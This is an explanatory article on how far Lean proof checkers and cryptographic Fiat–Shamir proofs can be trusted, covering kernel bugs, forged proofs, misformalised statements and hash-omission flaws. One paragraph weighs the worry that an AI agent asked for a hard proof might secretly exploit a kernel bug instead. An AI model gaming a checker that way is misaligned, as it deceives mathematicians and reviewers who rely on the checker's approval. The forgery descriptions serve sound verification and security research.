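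The last bug was outside the logic, in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs and for the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when to free it. The counter had 32 bits, and a forger could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using, and a forger could extend this into a proof of False. The runtime now freezes an object whose counter overflows. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe from this bug.

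All three require deliberately constructed input, so they are a danger to people who check strangers' proofs but hardly matter to a mathematician checking their own.

The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because earlier versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. GMP was already part of the trusted base, although it was not written for checking proofs.

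In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported another bug outside the kernel. Anthropic had published a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem. Ilunga's fake proof fit in a screenshot, and Lean 4.33.1 marked it as correct. It exploited a memory error in a function that extracts substrings. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found the error while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Ilunga says that this was not a kernel soundness bug, but a user who saw only Lean's marks of approval could not have told the difference.

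### Paulson's objection and de Moura's reply

Lean's developers had long recommended checking important proofs with more than one program. Lean (2026) argued in a June 2026 talk that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The kernels did not disagree about the Collatz proof.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. To allow a second check, a proof assistant must store complete proof terms, which take up a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

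Isabelle and its relatives follow a design by Robin Milner in which a theorem is a value of a protected type. The programming language allows only the kernel's functions to create such values, and each function applies one rule of inference. Once the kernel has created a theorem, it can discard the steps that led to it.

Paulson also wants fewer rules in the kernel. Lean's kernel handles nested types directly, and Rocq's has had soundness bugs in its treatment of recursive functions with pattern matching. In the HOL family of proof assistants, developers construct data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to users who care most about soundness.

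De Moura answers that independent checkers have caught errors, in a 2022 case and again with the bugs found after Collatz. The later record is good but has a gap.

| Flaw in the official system | Nanoda's response to a proof exploiting it |
|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | Accepted by a week-old version, because of a different bug |
| First group of August bugs | Rejected |
| Stored comparisons | Rejected two different exploits |
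| Data taken out of a proof | Accepted, because of the same flaw |
| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected |

De Moura said on 1 August that nanoda caught all of the new bugs, which was true of the first group. The later forgery that passed both checkers is more worrying than Collatz in one respect, because a single idea was enough to defeat both.

De Moura and Paulson are also counting different things. In August, the AI search had already found the kernel's mistakes, and nanoda's rejections showed that it would have stopped proofs that used them. Paulson complained that no mistake had been discovered through a second checker's disagreement. The August evidence is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a stranger's proof, and it favours running nanoda. It doesn't refute Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel, because the two precautions address different problems and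 a designer could adopt both.

### Random faults and deliberate ones

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A faulty proof then passes both with probability 1/1000 × 1/1000, or one in a million. Without the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated, the formula is:

Pr(both accept) = Pr(A accepts) × Pr(B accepts, given that A accepted)

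For honest errors, the second factor is often small. A mathematician who misapplies a lemma is unlikely to do so in a way that matches a bug in nanoda. The second factor is much larger when the checkers share code. lean4lean inherited the official kernel's mistake in handling definitions of nested types, so for a proof exploiting that mistake the second factor was close to 1, and adding lean4lean as a second checker gave almost no extra protection. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Checkers with no code in common can also reflect the same misunderstanding, as nanoda and the official kernel did in their handling of data in proofs.

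A forger needs only one proof that fools both checkers. The rarity of such proofs among all faulty proofs offers little protection against someone who can read both programs and construct one deliberately. If it takes 100 hours to find a flaw in one checker, finding one in each takes about 200 hours, not the 100 × 100 hours that the multiplication above might suggest. The forger can then try to combine the two flaws in a single proof.

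A forger cannot always combine flaws in two checkers into one proof that passes both. Each checker reads the whole proof, so a step that exploits a flaw in the official kernel must also get past nanoda. This was possible in the Collatz proof because the official kernel completely ignored one expression, which could therefore contain whatever nanoda would misjudge. Many pairs of flaws cannot be combined this way. For example, if a step relies on one checker's miscalculation, the other will usually calculate correctly and reject the step.

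De Moura thinks a second checker still works, since the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. That seems right, as long as people take it to mean extra work for the forger and don't multiply small probabilities to get one in a million. The amount of work also depends on keeping both programs up to date, because once a fix is public, a forger can read what was wrong and target people who haven't installed it.

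### More checkers, and a shared set of tests

Since the summer, Lean's developers have made independent checking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes "lake check", a command introduced in version 4.35.0 that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. Its "paranoid" mode also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron. A further copy of the official kernel runs with a hardened memory allocator, so that memory corruption stops the program instead of silently changing its result.

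The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs proof checkers on a shared set of tests. It had five checkers in February 2026, according to a post by Breitner in the Zulip Chat Archive, and 36 by December, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. In a recent round, the tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by wrongful rejections and speed.

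Past forgeries become tests for proof checkers. One of them, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, draws on two of the August flaws, and a sound checker can reject it at either of two points. Anyone writing a new checker can download most of the tests and learn from earlier mistakes. The official kernel and nanoda both now reject all 97 invalid proofs, but this is limited evidence that they would reject a new forgery, because their developers had seen the tests and a forger looks for a flaw that no test covers.

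### Checkers with a proof of their own

Testing finds particular bugs, but ruling out bugs that nobody has thought of requires a proof that the checker never accepts a false claim. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for years. As of August 2026, it did not yet cover data type definitions, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expected that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

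*Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a quicker approach that Breitner tried. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in set theory as it ran. This resembles the approach used with Boogie, where a tool validates each run instead of the whole program. The modified checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the bookkeeping and extra checks made it too slow, so Breitner abandoned it.

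Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models, a by-product that survived, constructs any Lean data type from five basic ones and supplies proofs that the usual rules for it hold. This is close to what Paulson recommended, since the rules for complicated types become theorems and the kernel no longer has to assume them. The tool also caught both exploits of the stored comparisons.

Con-leche followed. Claude wrote this checker in Lean and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Breitner. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type t corresponds to a set ⟦t⟧, and each term e of that type corresponds to a member of the set:

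if con-leche accepts that e has type t, then ⟦e⟧ ∈ ⟦t⟧

False has no constructors, so ⟦False⟧ is the empty set. Any proof of False that con-leche accepted would correspond to a member of this set, but the set has none. So con-leche can't accept a proof of False, however carefully a forger has studied its code, as long as the assumptions behind its soundness proof hold.

Those assumptions are substantial:

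- The set theory used for the model must be consistent. Mathematicians rely on similar theories throughout their work, and few lose sleep over this.
- The proof about con-leche must be correct, and the official Lean kernel is what checked it. There is some circularity here, since a bug in the official kernel could in principle let through a false proof that con-leche is sound. The worry is smaller than it looks, because con-leche is itself one of the Arena's large tests, and nanoda accepts it too.
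- The compiler and the runtime must turn con-leche's code into a program that behaves as the code specifies. The proof covers the algorithm, and the computer runs machine code.

The runtime is the weakest point. Two of the summer's forgeries exploited it. According to kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, someone had already found a buffer overflow there in April, a bug that lets a program write beyond the memory set aside for it.

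Con-ron is meant to reduce this risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Con-ron's compiler and runtime are different from con-leche's, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both would contain the same bug. This is a better use of two checkers than the pairing that failed in July, where each program could add its own mistakes in logic. The proof, if correct, rules out such mistakes in both con-leche and con-ron, so a forger needs matching faults in two unrelated sets of software tools. But the two checkers share one algorithm and one proof, so a mistake in the proof could affect both.

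This does not make either checker accept invalid proofs or run much slower. In the Arena, both reject 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and decline to judge the other three. They also decline to judge six of the valid proofs, so some honest users will need another checker. Con-leche takes about half as much computing time there as the official kernel to check Mathlib.

### The Riemann hypothesis, and proofs too large to recheck

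In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and people used con-leche to check it. After the Collatz affair, they had good reason not to rely on the official kernel alone. A pass from con-leche is evidence that the proof doesn't exploit a bug in the official kernel's logic, but no kernel can establish that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

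Some of the interest in verified checkers came from the fear that an AI agent told to prove a difficult theorem might secretly look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical. He has not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, only publicity stunts arranged to look that way. The cases from 2026 fit his observation, because Stérin and Selsam set out to find bugs. This is one expert's observation and doesn't guarantee how future models will behave, but a forgery would also be hard to keep hidden, because the proof remains available and anyone who reruns it after the relevant bug is fixed will see it fail.

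That depends on people being able to rerun proofs, which is getting harder. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of code, and one project on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture in information theory has more than 50 million. De Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and says that the current method of exporting everything and rechecking it from the start will not scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on checkers that recheck only the parts that changed.

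## Valid proofs of the wrong statement or from added assumptions

Even a kernel that can recheck a whole proof isn't given the English sentence that the formal statement is supposed to express, so someone has to compare the two.

Logicians raised this problem long before AI systems wrote proofs. Pollack (1997) asked how anyone could believe Fermat's Last Theorem when given only computer files said to contain a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), on a problem about packing spheres, lists questions for an auditor, including whether the right theorem was formalised and whether anyone added unapproved axioms. That project took about 20 work-years, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. AI systems can now translate mathematics into formal language, which is called autoformalisation, in days, and often nobody has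 read the result.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like this theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

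This slip can't lead to a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. It could lead to a fake disproof, because anyone can refute the formal statement with three zeros and announce that Fermat was wrong. Write F for the formal statement and I for the intended one. Then:

- A proof of F establishes I only if F ⇒ I.
- A disproof of F refutes I only if I ⇒ F.

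The version with zeros is stronger than the real theorem, so it meets the first condition and fails the second. A mathematician who makes a statement too strong in this way will probably notice, because the proof never works. If the statement is too weak, they get no such warning, because the proof becomes easier.

*ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean projects, describes a common source of mistakes in formal statements. Many of Lean's functions return a default value where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, for example, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem in Lean. A formula whose divisor might be zero can therefore mean something its author never considered.

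### Four questions for AI-written proofs

The Xena Project post proposes four questions to ask about a Lean project, above all one that an AI system wrote:

1. Is the formal statement the same claim as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it really prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the official kernel?

Even compiling a proof can take a lot of computing resources. The post's author had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

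The post applies the first question to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, although the post's author has no reason to expect failures.

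A project can also contain many valid proofs without proving its goal. *ProofVMM* traces a contribution to the platform Prove2Me in which 21 theorems passed the kernel. None was a step toward the platform's target theorem, which remained unproved. The contributor had stated the conditions of the narrower result, so this was a mismatch of scope rather than deception.

An expert can answer the first question in a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem, but some other results take far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thinks the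 strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

That evidence is good against a definition that garbles one of the finite simple groups. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, so the real group would be missing from the list and the proof should fail. The evidence is much weaker against a definition that lets extra groups onto the list, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

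Agreement between kernels does not settle any of this. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the results of applying the four questions to 26 Lean files from a website written by AI agents. Six kernels accepted every file, but the site's agents compared the web pages with the files, and found and corrected 13 statements that claimed more than the files prove. They listed 20 further mismatches to deal with later. In most of these, the theorem holds for a definition written in the Lean file, but the web page makes the claim about the real thing being modelled.

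### A Goldbach "proof" that six kernels accepted

A forger would choose a weak statement on purpose. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with Goldbach's conjecture, in the form that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The misleading version keeps the primes and the even numbers, but replaces the equation p + q = n with:

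(p + q) ∸ n = 0

The symbol ∸ stands for Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, which gives 0 when the ordinary answer would be negative. The new equation therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes p = q = 3 satisfy it for every n in the range. For n = 20, ordinary subtraction gives 6 − 20 = −14, and Lean's gives 0.

Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, an online version of Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, since the formal statement is true, its proof is valid, and Karazoupis had added no axioms. An audit with ordinary integer arithmetic then tested the prime pair 3 and 3 against 999,998 even targets. The pair added up to the target only at n = 6.

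The audit took little work because the proof lists its primes, so anyone can add them up. Many proofs contain nothing so easy to calculate. Another warning sign is a proof that is far too short for a famous problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used AI auditors to look for this, on the grounds that a surprisingly simple proof or disproof indicates a wrongly stated theorem. A forger could respond by hiding the short proof in a long one, and Karazoupis worries that a single weakened relation could go unnoticed among millions of lines.

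The experiment shows that a pass can accompany a misleading claim, as anyone familiar with Lean would expect, but not how often this happens. The best evidence on frequency is informal. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users started by Rute (2025), the mathematician Boris Alexeev called misformalisation the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

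### When the screen shows a different theorem

Careful reading isn't always enough, because the kernel checks terms, while the reader sees the notation that a separate program prints for them. An earlier post by Rute in the Zulip Chat Archive describes how a file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication. Lean then accepts and displays the theorem "1 + 0 = 0", but the statement the kernel checked is 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. None of the checking tools that Lean's developers supported in May 2025 detected the redefinition.

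Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, gave this kind of problem its name, after the same Pollack who asked about Fermat's Last Theorem. On the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle, Kubota quotes the definition. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can "correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". Write print(t) for the text that the system displays for a term t, and parse(s) for the term that it reads from a text s. The requirement is then:

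parse(print(t)) = t

A system can fail this test, for example, if it lets a variable have the same name as a constant. The printed text doesn't show which of the two the name refers to, so reading the text back can produce a different formula. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives an example in which the choice of a variable's name makes a theorem look false.

A system can pass the test and still display formulas misleadingly. Mark Adams, the developer of the proof assistant HOL Zero, pointed out in reply to Kubota that a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". Every formula would pass, but the display would mislead readers. Rute's redefined plus sign passes for the same reason, since inside that file Lean parses "1 + 0 = 0" as a statement about multiplication. Adams calls the missing property faithfulness. Testing for it requires notation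 whose meaning the proof's author can't change.

### Axioms, gaps and compiled code

A valid proof can also rely on an added assumption. If a proof of theorem T assumes A, the kernel has established only that A implies T. If A is false, the proof gives no reason to believe T, and if A contradicts the other axioms, every statement becomes provable.

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those it inherits from imported files. Lean's current manual, in a chapter on validating proofs, gives three that a reader should expect to see:

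- Propositional extensionality makes two claims equal if each implies the other.
- Choice provides a member of any type that has at least one.
- Quotient soundness makes related objects equal once a user has grouped them into classes.

Accepting these is a modest commitment by mathematicians' standards. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean's logic yields exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic as ordinary set theory plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sizes. Second-order arithmetic covers claims about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

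The list of axioms also shows when a proof is unfinished. Lean users can write the word "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom. Lean's editor still marks a theorem as approved if the gap is in another result it depends on, so the marks alone don't show that a proof is complete. In 2025 a user noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI model for writing Lean proofs, were not real proofs. According to a history of such incidents by Niels Voss in the discussion that Rute started, these proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed search leave a gap without any warning. Listing the axioms would have exposed the gaps.

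Some added axioms are defensible, such as when an author openly assumes an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute estimates that every axiom, even one like this, makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The axiom list does not show assumptions that an author makes part of the theorem. "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then T" needs no extra axiom, and a long formal statement can hide such a condition in a definition whose name does not suggest one. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, describes an audit for hidden conditions. A script flagged definitions whose names suggested unproved obligations, and the auditors compared each one with the published statement. They found no assumptions that were missing from the published statements.

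The list of axioms can also change even when the proof stays the same. Artificial Wasteland ran the same one-line proof in two consecutive versions of Lean, and the newer version added the axiom of choice to the list because Lean had started using a different proof of a library fact. The theorem's meaning was the same, so an extra standard axiom is not a sign of forgery.

Compiled evaluation is a more serious addition. If a theorem depends on checking a million cases, the kernel can work through them from the definitions, but this is slow. Lean can instead compile the check into machine code, run it, and add the answer as an axiom. The kernel can't confirm the answer because it has no access to the compiler. The trusted base then includes the compiler and every faster routine that a library substitutes for an official definition. If one of these routines ever gives a different result from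 its definition, a forger may be able to prove a false statement.

Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on such a disagreement. The faulty substring function should return an empty text when asked for one character at a position far beyond the end of a text. Its logical definition does this, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Ilunga explains that ordinary evaluation proved the result was empty and compiled evaluation proved it wasn't, which is a contradiction from which anything can be proved. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the flaw. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report.

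Anyone who checked the fake proof's axiom list could easily detect the forgery, because the list had a fourth entry whose name showed that it came from compiled evaluation. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation, so a reader can see how many answers a proof takes from the compiler. Honest proofs also use compiled evaluation. The Lean proofs that the company Harmonic published for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad relied on it, and Kim Morrison, a Lean expert, checked each use by hand before judging them acceptable.

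### Fixing the statement before the proof arrives

Comparator prevents most of these tricks by taking the statement out of the prover's hands. Someone the reader trusts first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with its proof left blank, and a list of permitted axioms. The prover returns a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the result, and accepts only if three conditions hold, according to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation:

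- The two theorems match exactly, along with every definition that their statements use.
- The proof relies on no axiom outside the permitted list.
- The kernel accepts the proof, as do any further kernels the user has chosen.

The first condition defeats the redefined plus sign, because the challenge file uses ordinary addition.

| Trick | Does a sound kernel accept it? | Does the axiom list reveal it? | Does Comparator reject it? |
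|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in an imported result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False answer from compiled code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plus sign that means multiplication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goldbach with ∸ | Yes | No | Only if the challenge file has p + q = n |

The last row explains how Karazoupis got a pass. The misleading equation was already in the statement that Comparator took as its target.

A person must therefore still read the challenge file and every definition it imports from outside a trusted library. Rute would like the Lean community to prepare challenge files, with Mathlib as their only import, for well-known open problems. Experts could then examine each statement before anyone submitted a proof of it.

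Some challenges also leave a definition for the prover to fill in, and these need another check after the proof is submitted. Lean's developers give the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The prover must supply an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. If the prover supplies the hypothesis itself as the answer, the proof is trivial. Comparator accepts this, although a human reader can immediately see that it doesn't answer the question.

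### Does the Lean proof vouch for the written one?

A formal proof can have a faithful statement and a clean axiom list without being evidence that the paper's written argument is right. This became a point of dispute over OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript with a Lean version that took a further 17 hours to produce and verify. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this kind of formal checking may give no confidence in the written argument. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the manuscript contains an error.

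An AI system translating a written proof into Lean is given the proof and a formal statement, and it revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Acceptance doesn't depend on whether the Lean proof follows the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI system can succeed only by departing from it.

One demonstration uses p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem passed even though the argument the user had asked about was wrong.

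Bastounis and colleagues compare two estimates in the Navier–Stokes manuscript with their Lean versions. One estimate bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F, using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version uses the first m + 5, so its result is weaker. The other estimate bounds an effect of pressure using only a measure of how far two solutions differ. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and it comes from a different argument.

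The first mismatch looks harmless. In the manuscript's argument, four extra derivatives leave a sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³ over all pairs of whole numbers k. In two dimensions such a sum converges for any power above 2, so the sharper estimate holds. The Lean proof reaches the theorem with a weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on the sharper one. But a mathematician can't cite the Lean proof as verification of the manuscript's estimate.

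The examples establish the claim in the paper's subtitle, that Lean verification doesn't guarantee a correct written proof. But "no confidence" is too strong as a general rule. Knowing that a theorem is true rules out a false conclusion, which is one way its written proof could be wrong. And where the Lean proof follows the manuscript step by step, it supports those steps. Readers have to check how closely it follows for each project. In the quantum complexity project, reviewers compared the definitions and intermediate lemmas with the paper's own proofs, so the formal version is also evidence about the written argument.

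Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). People can still compare particular proofs, just as they routinely prove that particular programs stop. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in less than four minutes once researchers had told it where to look, although confirming them by hand was slow.

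The paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply so far, but two essays from November 2026 are relevant to it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He does not consider a certificate a substitute for studying an argument until he is convinced. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) is more enthusiastic and explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with AI. Mathematicians who do this are well placed to notice when the Lean proof takes a different route, because they know what the written proof was meant to do.

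## Cryptographic proofs whose challenges come from a public hash function

Rechecking a Lean proof takes longer as the proof grows, and the person checking needs the whole proof. Cryptographic proof systems avoid both problems. A prover can carry out a computation of a billion steps and attach a short proof, which a verifier checks in well under a second without repeating the computation or seeing all of its inputs. These systems are used mainly in blockchains, where one computer processes thousands of payments and the others check a short proof that it followed the rules. But the verifier has to accept a small chance of error, and usually has to assume that the prover has limited computing power.

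### Commit, challenge, response

Most of these systems start out as an interactive proof. The prover first sends a commitment, a short value that ties the prover to its data. The verifier then sends a random challenge. The prover answers and shows that the answer fits the commitment.

Suppose a prover claims that two polynomials are the same, using arithmetic modulo 101. It has committed to f(x) = x² and g(x) = 3x − 2, so the claim is false. Their difference is x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2), which is zero only at x = 1 and x = 2. If the verifier picks one of the 101 values of x at random and compares f and g there, it wrongly accepts with probability 2/101, or about 2%.

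Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d values. If there are p values to choose from, the soundness error is at most d/p. Real systems make p very large. With a degree of about a million (2²⁰) and 2²⁵⁶ possible values, the error is at most 2⁻²³⁶.

This check works only if the prover commits to its polynomials before it learns the challenge. A prover that knew the verifier would test x = 2 could choose any two polynomials that agree there and differ everywhere else.

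To use this test on a computation, the prover has to turn the computation into polynomials. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024), in *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, give a small example based on PLONK, a widely used proof system from 2019. The prover claims to know a number w for which (3 + 2) × (2 × w) = 10. It knows that w = 1 works, so it fills in a table with one row for each operation:

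| Operation | Left input | Right input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Multiply | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Each row must be correct arithmetic, and the rows must be consistent, so the 5 that comes out of the first row must be the 5 that goes into the third. PLONK turns each column into a polynomial and combines these rules into a single equation between polynomials. The verifier tests the equation at a random point, which takes hardly more work for a million rows than for three.

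### Replacing the verifier's coin flips with a hash

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges, because someone who reads the transcript later can't rule out that the prover and the verifier agreed on the challenges in advance.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed taking the challenges from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any input into a short, random-looking value. Write H for the hash function, x for the claim and a₁, a₂, … for the prover's messages. The challenges are then:

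- c₁ = H(x, a₁)
- c₂ = H(x, a₁, a₂)
- and so on, with every earlier message included each time.

The prover computes the challenges itself, answers them and publishes its messages as a certificate. Anyone can recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks, even years later. A prover that wants a different challenge can change its first message, a₁, but the new challenge will be just as hard to predict.

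The Fiat–Shamir transform applies only to protocols in which the verifier can safely reveal its random choices. It would break the exchange about squares modulo x, because the prover could compute the verifier's hidden coin flips from the public hash.

The usual proof that the transform is sound treats H as a random oracle, the idealised function that Micali also used. It assumes that each new input receives an independent random value, and that the prover can learn these values only by querying H on one input at a time. For a protocol with one challenge and a soundness error of ε, a prover who makes q queries then succeeds with probability at most about q × ε.

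Protocols with several challenges must also have state-restoration soundness, which means they remain sound even when the prover can return to any earlier point in the exchange and ask for a new challenge from there.

### Retrying in private

In a live exchange, the verifier sees each failed attempt and can refuse to continue. A prover who computes its own challenges can retry in private, as with any other certificate. An error of one in four billion (2⁻³²) may be good enough for a live exchange, but it offers little protection here:

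| Soundness error | Average attempts needed | Time at a million attempts a second | Time with a million such computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³² | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| 2⁻⁶⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years | 7 months |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10¹⁹ years |

Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, describe how the makers of several threshold-signature libraries ran into this problem. These libraries let a group share control of a signing key, so that no member can use it alone. People use them to guard large holdings of cryptocurrency. During setup, members have to prove that one number is a power of another, modulo a third.

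The standard proof uses challenges of 0 or 1 and needs many repetitions, because a cheat passes each one with probability ½. Repeating it 128 times seemed slow, so some programmers ran it once with a challenge drawn from 2²⁵⁶ values, expecting a cheat's chance of passing to shrink to match. However, for some false claims, a cheat can answer every even challenge. Half the challenges are even however wide the range is, so the cheat's chance of passing was still ½.

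A cheat who wanted to recover the key from only a few signatures needed a more ambitious false claim, which might pass one time in 2³². In a live exchange, the claim would almost certainly fail and the other members would catch the cheat. When the challenge came from a hash, the cheat could keep trying until a claim passed. Libraries from Zengo, Axelar and ING Bank had this flaw.

Security also depends on whether the rounds of a protocol are hashed one at a time or together. Suppose a protocol has 128 rounds, and a cheat passes each with probability ½. In a live exchange, the cheat passes them all with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. If the designer instead derives the challenges by hashing one round after another, the cheat can retry the first round until it succeeds, keep that result and move on to the second. Each round takes two attempts on average, so the whole forgery takes about 256. Committing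 to all 128 rounds at once and taking every challenge from a single hash prevents this, because the cheat then has to pass every round in the same attempt.

### Messages left out of the hash

The random-oracle proof applies only if the code hashes everything it should. Programmers have often left something out, which usually lets a forger prove false claims at will.

In weak Fiat–Shamir, the code leaves the claim x out of the hash and computes the challenge as c₁ = H(a₁) instead of H(x, a₁). This can be safe when someone else has already fixed the claim. If the prover can choose the claim, it can write the proof first and then look for a claim that fits. In PLONK, finding that claim means solving one linear equation, so a forger can freely set all but one of the claim's public numbers.

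The last number looks random, which limits the damage if the application would reject such a value. But Nguyen and colleagues note that private payment systems often include a random number in each payment to stop anyone spending the same money twice.

Dao and colleagues surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 cases of weak Fiat–Shamir across 12 proof systems. In two blockchain protocols, the flaw would have let a forger create unlimited currency. Earlier researchers had found the same mistake in the voting systems Helios and sVote. Programmers can fix the flaw by hashing the whole claim, including any public parameters, or a digest of the claim if it is very long. Dao and colleagues also built a tool called Decree to help programmers avoid the mistake.

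SnarkJS, a popular software package for producing these proofs, computed several challenges from only the prover's latest message. A forger could choose a later message first, then change an earlier one without affecting the later challenge. The flaw lasted from May 2021, when SnarkJS first supported PLONK, until version 0.7.0 fixed it in May 2023. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no losses, though nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub were using the package when they wrote. They recommend including the previous challenge in each new hash, so that every challenge depends on everything before it.

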